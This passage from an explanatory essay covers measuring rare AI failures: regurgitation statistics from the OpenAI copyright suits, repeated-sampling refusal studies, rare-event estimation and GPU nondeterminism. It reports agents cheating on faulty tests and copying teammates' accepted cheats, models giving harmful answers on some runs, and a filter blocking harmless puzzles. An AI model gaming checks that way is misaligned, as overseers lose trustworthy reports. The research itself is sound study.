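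District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order on 8 August. She relied on a distinction between two kinds of work product (material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit). An opponent who badly needs factual work product, such as a record of what a witness saw, can sometimes get it. Opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions or legal theories, is "virtually undiscoverable", according to the decision as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024). Martínez-Olguín held that the prompts were opinion work product because they reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. McGuireWoods (2024) explains that the plaintiffs had given up protection only for the prompts in their complaint.

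A court may therefore see only the successful attempts. If lawyers test 200 books and get a damaging output for five, they can put those five in the complaint, and under this ruling the defendant can't make them reveal the results for the other 195.

This isn't dishonest, since a complaint has to set out a plausible claim and nobody expects lawyers to include the other side's best evidence. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It protects tests by lawyers, but an expert witness must normally disclose the data behind an opinion. The number of attempts is therefore more likely to come out once experts testify, as happened in the Times case.

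### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had produced for ordinary users, so in May 2024 they asked for records of conversations related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it stored old conversations in a compressed form that it couldn't readily search, and the two sides began to negotiate over a sample.

OpenAI (2025) describes how it and the publishers arrived at a sample of conversations. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million the following month. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. That August, they picked the conversations from a list that showed metadata, such as dates, but not what anyone had said. Neither side could therefore have filled the original list with outputs that suited it.

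They then fought over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to run search terms and provide only the conversations that might involve the publishers' articles. The publishers had estimated these at 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI argued that the rest were private and irrelevant, which News Plaintiffs (2025) called a pretext for withholding evidence.

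Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million logs, with identifying details removed, and refused in December to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Wang had found that even conversations without the publishers' content could be relevant to fair use, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

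OpenAI had asked for the misses in *Tremblay* and was now trying to withhold them. The cases differ, because these misses were other people's private conversations. The publishers could also have calculated a rate without them, since the sample was known to contain 20 million conversations. But they needed the full text to check the count of hits, because a search for the newspaper's name would overlook a conversation in which ChatGPT reproduced an article without naming its source.

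### Twenty-four hits

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or about one in 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). (Another sample of the same size might contain more or fewer cases, but a true average below 15 or above 36 would be surprising.) The longest copied passages OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words, far shorter than those in Exhibit J. In the parallel suits by book authors, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

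OpenAI also listed rates from the publishers' own experts, which ranged from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The lowest rate, from The Intercept's expert, must come from a collection larger than the 20 million conversations, because a single hit in 20 million is 0.000005%. Each expert presumably searched only for the client's own articles, so a low rate may partly reflect the publisher's small size.

The figure of one in 830,000 counts every conversation as an attempt, including those about recipes, homework and code. If the publishers' estimate was right and only 200 to 1,200 conversations related to their articles, the 24 hits would be between 2% and 12% of those. The estimate predates the search, so these percentages are rough. OpenAI could fairly reply that the one-in-830,000 rate is the relevant one for market harm, because it reflects how seldom people ask ChatGPT for old news.

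A tiny rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations, and at the same rate, 10 billion of them would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages, though probably short ones. OpenAI relies on a 2015 appeal ruling in favour of Google Books. The court held that some lost sales aren't enough to defeat fair use and that the effect on the market must be "meaningful or significant". Twelve thousand passages of a few dozen words, spread over millions of articles, may well not meet that standard.

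### Whether the sample is fair

The publishers' July 2026 motion asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. They said OpenAI had let its routine deletions remove about 5% of the chosen conversations, despite a May 2025 order to preserve them, and had substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total replaced at 10%, though these figures add up to closer to 9%.

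They also objected that OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, had 19 billion redactions. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the motion in August by saying that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices.

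The substitutions probably didn't change the overall rate much. If 2 million of the original conversations are missing, and ChatGPT regurgitated ten times as often in those as in the rest, they would have contained about 24 hits. The total would nearly double, but the overall rate would still be far below one in 100,000. It would reach one in 10,000 only if ChatGPT had regurgitated more than 800 times as often in the missing conversations as in the rest.

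The publishers say the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, and they have separate claims about those conversations. The figure for web searches could be badly wrong even if the average over 20 million conversations were nearly right.

The publishers still want to use the sample themselves, "not as a representative data set" but to show how OpenAI's products work. They can do so consistently, because a skewed sample can prove that something happened even if it can't prove how often.

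Timing may matter more than the substitutions. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. The 120 million that the publishers had originally requested ran from December 2022 to November 2024, and the 20 million presumably cover the same period. If so, they may mix conversations from before and after the filter. If, for example, a tenth of them came before the filter and contained all 24 hits, the rate before the filter would be ten times the average and the rate after it close to zero. However, the earlier conversations might have their own problems, since OpenAI called the additional data it was resisting handing over "non-representative" and incomplete.

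### What a random sample can miss

Even a perfect random sample of 20 million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 100 million. The chance of seeing none is

$$(1-10^{-8})^{20{,}000{,}000} \approx 82\%$$

The same failure would happen about 100 times in 10 billion conversations. With the 120 million conversations the publishers asked for, the chance of missing it falls to 30%, and with 1.4 billion it is less than one in a million. OpenAI's smaller sample was large enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in a million conversations, but not to rule out a much rarer and perhaps much worse failure, such as ChatGPT reproducing a whole article.

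A sample of real use also can't show what a model would do if somebody tried hard to extract an article. OpenAI's brief describes experiments that both sides ran to test this. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly selected articles, got more than 68,000 outputs, and found no regurgitation. He then tried more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each news outlet, and extracted 2.3% of their content on average.

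Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that weren't public and with settings that ChatGPT users can't change. They extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and from those they got less than 4.4% of the text on average.

Even 2.6% of a very large collection is a lot, though OpenAI presents all these numbers as tiny. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the five publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If the three in this experiment own most of them and the true share is close to 2.6%, the experts extracted text from well over 100,000 articles. The average of 4.4% could also include a few articles extracted almost whole, along with many from which the experts got only a sentence or two. Such cases would not show up in OpenAI's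 favourable comparison of that average with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs in the Google Books case extracted.

The experiments favour OpenAI on ordinary use. If about 2.6% of articles can be partly extracted, a random selection of 710 should include about 18 of them. OpenAI's expert got no memorised text from any of those in tens of thousands of outputs, which suggests that ordinary questions seldom produce it. Exhibit J is compatible with this, because its prompts weren't ordinary questions.

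### Where the case stands

The publishers also asked for summary judgment on 4 September, but only on training, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) explains. They emphasise how many articles OpenAI copied, rather than how often ChatGPT repeats them. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) contrasts the publishers' 10.8 million articles with OpenAI's 24 reproductions. If Stein decides that copying articles for training was unlawful regardless of ChatGPT's output, the rate of regurgitation will matter much less.

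OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in a brief on 23 October. Stein had apparently not ruled on the motions by late November, since OpenAI's running list of events in the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, included no decision on them. A ruling that training was fair use might not settle every claim about outputs, because OpenAI accepts in a footnote to its September brief that a claim about any particular output would require a separate infringement analysis.

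## Asking the same question 10,000 times

In the copyright suits, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to find out how much text they could extract from OpenAI's models. Measuring how often a model fails on a single prompt is simpler. A researcher can download an open model (one whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine its output), give it the same prompt thousands of times with the same settings, and count the failures.

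Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. One example is how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests used none of the tricks people have found for getting round a model's safety training. Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

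| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test of Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request at temperature 0 would have shown five harmful answers and 308 acceptable ones. Over 10,000 runs, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to about 230 of the 313 requests. When asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in two sentences on one run and began listing steps on another.

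The right-hand column counts every request that produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, whether it did so once or 9,000 times, so it is not a failure rate. If every request had a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, about 63% of requests would appear in that column, even though 9,999 in every 10,000 answers were fine.

More runs also changed which model looked safer. With few runs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 runs per request it gave them to more. This can happen if one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Which model is safer then depends partly on whether users can try again after a refusal.

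With so many runs, even a very accurate grader could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would put 63% of perfectly safe requests in the right-hand column. If the grader's error rate were the same for every model, it could be no higher than about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would by itself have pushed Olmo past 17.9%. That is too low to explain Llama's 74%. The grader might still make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', and Angell and colleagues list grading errors among their method's limitations.

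### What clean runs and failed runs can exclude

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all come out clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a failure probability of one in 10,000, a hundred runs will all be clean 99% of the time. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 30{,}000$$

runs. Even 10,000 runs would miss it 37% of the time.

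The same formula can put an upper limit on an unknown failure probability. The usual statistical standard, 95% confidence, excludes any value of $p$ that would have given the observed result less than 5% of the time. After $n$ clean runs, the largest remaining value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, that value is about $3/n$. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure probability is below about 3%. If a bad answer used to appear in 0.7% of runs, a developer would need about 430 clean runs to show by this standard that the rate had fallen at all.

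Failures can exclude low rates in the same way. Suppose someone announces that they will run a prompt once and publish the output, and the output is a failure. The chance of that was the failure rate $p$, so the result excludes any rate below 5%. If someone instead picked the failure from a million users' attempts, the relevant chance is that at least one of the million attempts fails, which is $1-(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$. This reaches 5% when $p$ is about one in 20 million, so the published failure is compatible with almost any rate a developer might claim.

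| Number of runs | If none fails, the rate is below | If at least one fails, the rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 195,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 20 million |

The announcement has to be public. If 1,000 people each try a prompt once and only the person who gets a failure posts it, the post was selected from 1,000 attempts, even though its author made only one. This is why undisclosed attempts mattered so much in the dispute over the newspaper's examples.

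A few more announced runs would help a critic a great deal. Two failures in two attempts exclude failure rates below 22%, and three in three exclude rates below 37%. A longer series can estimate the rate fairly closely. Ten failures in 10,000 runs, for example, put the failure probability between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

All this assumes that the runs are independent and that the prompt, context and settings stay the same. A thousand runs with the same seed might provide little more evidence than one. 95% confidence is also not a very demanding standard, because one announced attempt in 20 would produce a failure even if the true rate were exactly 5%. A developer with records of a million runs without a failure under the same conditions could reasonably regard a single failure as bad luck, though it would be odd not to run the prompt a few more times.

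Percentages this small are hard to judge, so *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) recommends converting them into the number of failures to expect at a realistic volume of use, $n \times p$.

### How often one run gives the usual verdict

Most safety tests run each prompt only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much the verdict on a prompt varies from run to run. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each request was run on each model at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five seeds at each temperature. These 20 settings produced 70,080 outputs in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, classified each output as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

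Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one verdict across the 20 settings. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with more than one verdict dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single run agreed with the majority verdict of the five runs at the same temperature:

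| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures slightly overstate how often a single run matches the majority, because that run is always one of the five used to determine the majority. The chance that a published harmful answer is untypical could also be more than one in ten, because Llama refused 83% of the time and the requests it always refused contribute no disagreements. If half of the disagreements at temperature 1 were non-refusals, nearly three in ten non-refusals would be untypical.

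High agreement also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, a single run and the majority of five will almost always both be refusals, so the test will record perfect agreement. Readers can therefore use Larsen's results to judge how far to trust an ordinary safety score, and Angell and colleagues' results to see what such a score can miss.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For nearly nine in ten, fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs got the same verdict. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the difference is large. Safety training may give models a clear rule about self-harm and a vague one about quoting a song.

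At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of these. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the 81 verdict changes for Qwen at that temperature. Outputs can also vary at temperature 0, and in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated runs changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts. With Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of 643 sets of identical answers, so a judge's error rate measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

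Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, grade the outputs of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen counted only the outputs they agreed on, the share of requests with a changing verdict fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole difference as judge error, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline answers, and the model may really be inconsistent on the requests that produce them.

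The judge's instructions can matter even more. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on which of 12 prompts the judge received. A critic and a developer could therefore use the same outputs and report failure rates that differ by a factor of nearly three. Publishing the outputs along with the count would let readers see the reason for the gap.

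### Estimating failures too rare to count

It takes several million runs to see a handful of one-in-a-million failures. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this work with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They take outputs from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then correct for the alteration. With $k$ outputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ from the altered version, the estimate is

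$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $p_{\text{target}}(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the altered version would.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 outputs from the altered version are harmful, and that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those texts. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 outputs, or a failure probability of one in 10,000.

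The estimate is right on average if the altered version can produce every harmful text that the original can. It can still be far off in a particular case if the two models tend to fail in different ways, because a few outputs with large weights then determine the result. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates generally matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

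They also tried the method on innocent questions. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an internet hoax. On one run Llama-3.1-8B replied that it could find no reliable information, and on another it described the animal as a real species. The failures people usually post are much more like this than like a request for a fake passport.

Importance sampling needs the probability of each text under both models, so a company can use it on its own model, but someone with access only to a chat window can't. Three more papers from 2026 explore other ways to estimate the rate of rare failures.

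In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) take all their outputs from the original model. While the model writes many answers at once, their software pauses at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. If it splits an answer into ten copies, each copy counts a tenth as much.

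In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had a failure rate of 2.59% over 10,000 ordinary runs of a request for disinformation. With about a thousand outputs, the new method gave an average estimate of 2.23%, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.79%. The new method was also closer on the two other requests that Liu and colleagues report in detail, but they ran only five trials of each, so its advantage is uncertain.

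The more useful difference may appear when people change the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after generating all the outputs, which raised the true rate to about 0.029%. They could reuse their old outputs and still get close to that figure. The importance-sampling estimate was 0.012%, because the altered model had concentrated on stories that counted as toxic under the old definition. People often dispute whether an answer was harmful, so it helps to have a sample that remains usable if the definition changes.

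Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only in very small models and for a simple event, the model choosing a particular next token. Some methods estimate exactly zero when they find no input that causes the event, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that the event can't happen. Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which kind of error matters more. An overestimate may waste effort on a false alarm, but an underestimate can hide a real danger, and a method that tends to overestimate does better when underestimates are penalized more heavily.

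*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works through a chat window because it needs only prompts and responses. The researchers tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, but the failure they measured in the two commercial models was runaway length, not harm. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in real use.

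### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues used an efficient method of estimating failure probabilities to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. It refused to reword the other four, which involved biological threats. None of the rewordings was an attempt to trick a model, but some had an enormous effect on the probability of failure.

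Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million. For one rewording that used synonyms, it was 28%. For Phi-4, the estimates were about one in a million and 19%.

Those are the most harmful of 25 rewordings, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance. To check, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and did 100 ordinary runs of each original and 100 of its worst rewording. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings, so most of the effect was real.

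A few of the rewordings changed the meaning slightly. In one original request, a customer wants to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording leaves out the trick. A model might well be more willing to help with the milder version, and a grader might be wrong to call that a failure.

Larger commercial models are sensitive to wording too, but the effect is easy to miss in an average. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harmful requests in five forms, including the original wording, a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Paraphrasing changed each model's overall refusal rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points. But the models failed on different requests in different forms, so the share of requests they failed on in at least one form was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share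 they failed on in the original wording.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what a model would deal with first and found no statistically reliable shift in the overall answers of four models. This may be because answers to individual questions shifted in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. Wording may also matter less for this kind of question than for requests close to the boundary of what a model will refuse.

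A sceptic checking a screenshot should copy the prompt exactly, because a slightly different wording could make the failure thousands of times less likely.

### What the model saw first

Runs of the same prompt are comparable only if the hidden context also stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked several models to score a pseudo-scientific statement. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs. Through the API, the same version gave a score of 25 every time. Ordinary sampling can't explain such a consistent difference, so the website presumably supplied instructions or settings that the API didn't.

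*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence about context, from 17 experiments with AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made its code pass the faulty test anyway had cheated.

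In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' submitted code. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Small changes to the text made a large difference. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even the neutral-sounding statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted had an effect. Among agents who had seen nobody else's work, 30 of 68 cheated if their instructions included that sentence and 4 of 68 if they didn't. (The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so the sentence wasn't quite the only difference.)

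A screenshot might show one of these agents cheating but leave out the shared file. A developer who then gave the same problem to a single agent ten times would have about an even chance of seeing no cheating, and might sincerely call the screenshot a fluke. With the file in place, nearly every run would reproduce the cheating.

Vaid's experiments are also a good example of how to count attempts. Vaid preregistered each one, writing down the design, the number of agents, the main outcome and the analysis before running it. Readers therefore know the total number of agents, 20,111, and can see that nobody chose the outcome to report after looking at the results. Language models did some of the grading, without being shown which condition each agent had been in.

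When agents can read each other's work, as they could on the German wiki, their failures are not independent, so the simple formula for clean runs doesn't apply. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model after testing it on far fewer prompts than the public will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, tried to predict what the larger number would bring. If prompt $i$ has failure probability $p_i$ and each prompt runs once, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ prompts is

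$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt fails often. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. But most of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to fail, so Jones and colleagues concentrated on predicting how often those would fail.

Jones and colleagues found a fairly regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The developer would have predicted a noticeable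 failure without having seen one. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is rough, but a developer who knew only that 900 prompts had produced no failure could say much less about the next 90,000. The tests involved requests for information about dangerous substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without the later safety training.

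For most of this work, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, they counted useful answers however they were worded, and their predictions of whether the worst prompt would fail in more than half of its runs were correct about three-quarters of the time. They also assumed that the public would send the same kind of prompts as the testers did, which would not hold if users learned from each other's successes.

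OpenAI has since tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply. The experiment kept everything that came before the reply, which nobody outside Google could properly do for the "please die" conversation. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in the simulated replies and, after the release, measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

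The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several models in the GPT-5 series. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame the error mainly on differences between the simulated system and the real one.

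They also acknowledge that simulating one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI's sample in the copyright suits has the same limitation.

### From small open models to leading ones

Angell et al. and Larsen tested small models, most of them from 2024. Larsen says that larger and commercial models may behave differently, so we can't assume that the 74% figure applies to ChatGPT or Claude.

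The arithmetic does carry over, since it depends only on the runs being independent. The finding that a model can refuse a request many times and then answer it very probably carries over too. Jones and colleagues found small but real failure probabilities in Claude models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the pseudo-scientific statement in 6 of 20 runs and scored it in the other 14.

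The size of the effect differs between studies. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports that the verdict never changed for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V3 across five repeats of 370 requests at temperature 0. For Larsen's four small models, the verdict changed on 5% to 12% of requests under similar conditions. The larger models look steadier, but five repeats at temperature 0 are too few to reveal a rare failure, and the two studies used different requests and judges.

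Vaid's results show how much leading models can differ. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of its runs when the file showed no accepted cheat, but in 86% when it showed one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where the file showed an accepted cheat. Those runs exclude a cheating rate above about 3.5%, but only for these tasks. They were six runs on each of 14 problems, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 84 different problems would have been.

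Outsiders also have less control over a leading model than over a downloaded one. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that users cannot set the temperature on current Claude models. It also reports that a separate safety filter blocked all 27 of its trial questions to Claude Opus 5, although they were harmless reasoning puzzles. A user's results depend on the filter as well as the model, and a company can change either without announcing it.

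Public conversations can partly make up for a researcher's lack of access to a company's own data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. An independent researcher who can pay for 100,000 replies could therefore roughly estimate how often a new commercial model misbehaves in ordinary use, without waiting for the company to publish an estimate.

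## One prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero

Rerunning a prompt at temperature zero may not settle a dispute over a single output. The model then takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which should reproduce a genuine output word for word, but the text often differs between runs. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

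All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but from that point the model was continuing two different texts. The 8 outputs can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 must have come from later splits among the 992.

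### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines give this example, in which the 0.1 vanishes if the computer adds it to a huge number first:

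$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

They also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

A token's score comes from an enormous number of such sums. The rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, the errors can change which one scores higher. The model then picks a different token, and all the text after it can change.

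The popular explanation for why the order of addition differs between two runs of the same prompt is timing. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do thousands of calculations at once. If the chip adds each result to the total as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which calculation finishes first.

That explanation is mostly wrong for language models. Some GPU operations do work that way, but text generation normally doesn't use them. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were all identical.

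### Other people's requests

The number of requests the server is handling does change. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. If the batch is large, each of the chip's processors can do a whole sum by itself. If the batch is small, that would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum among different processors and then adds up the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

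The number of other users therefore affects the batch size, the batch size affects the order of addition, and the order occasionally changes which token the model picks. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests. No text leaks from one user's conversation into another's, but the traffic at that moment helps determine the output, and neither a screenshot nor a full transcript records that traffic.

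The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of calculation in which the order could vary. One of them combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the work into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups another time, depending on how much of the chip is free. The new software always uses groups of 256, with one smaller group for the remainder.

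With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman outputs were identical. That is also strong evidence for the explanation, because the model, prompt and temperature were the same as before.

The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, a single GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens with ordinary software. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than with ordinary software. Much of the delay came from unoptimised code, so it could shrink further.

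### Different hardware and number formats

Batch invariance only helps if the checker uses the same kind of hardware and software as the original run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, reports what happens when both the hardware and the batch size change. Four open models were run at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems in 12 setups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

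They also compared three number formats. Bfloat16, a common choice for running language models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, float16 keeps 10, and float32 keeps 23. In bfloat16, the number 1.00012 is rounded to 1.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 setups was as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Bfloat16 | Float16 | Float32 |
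|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
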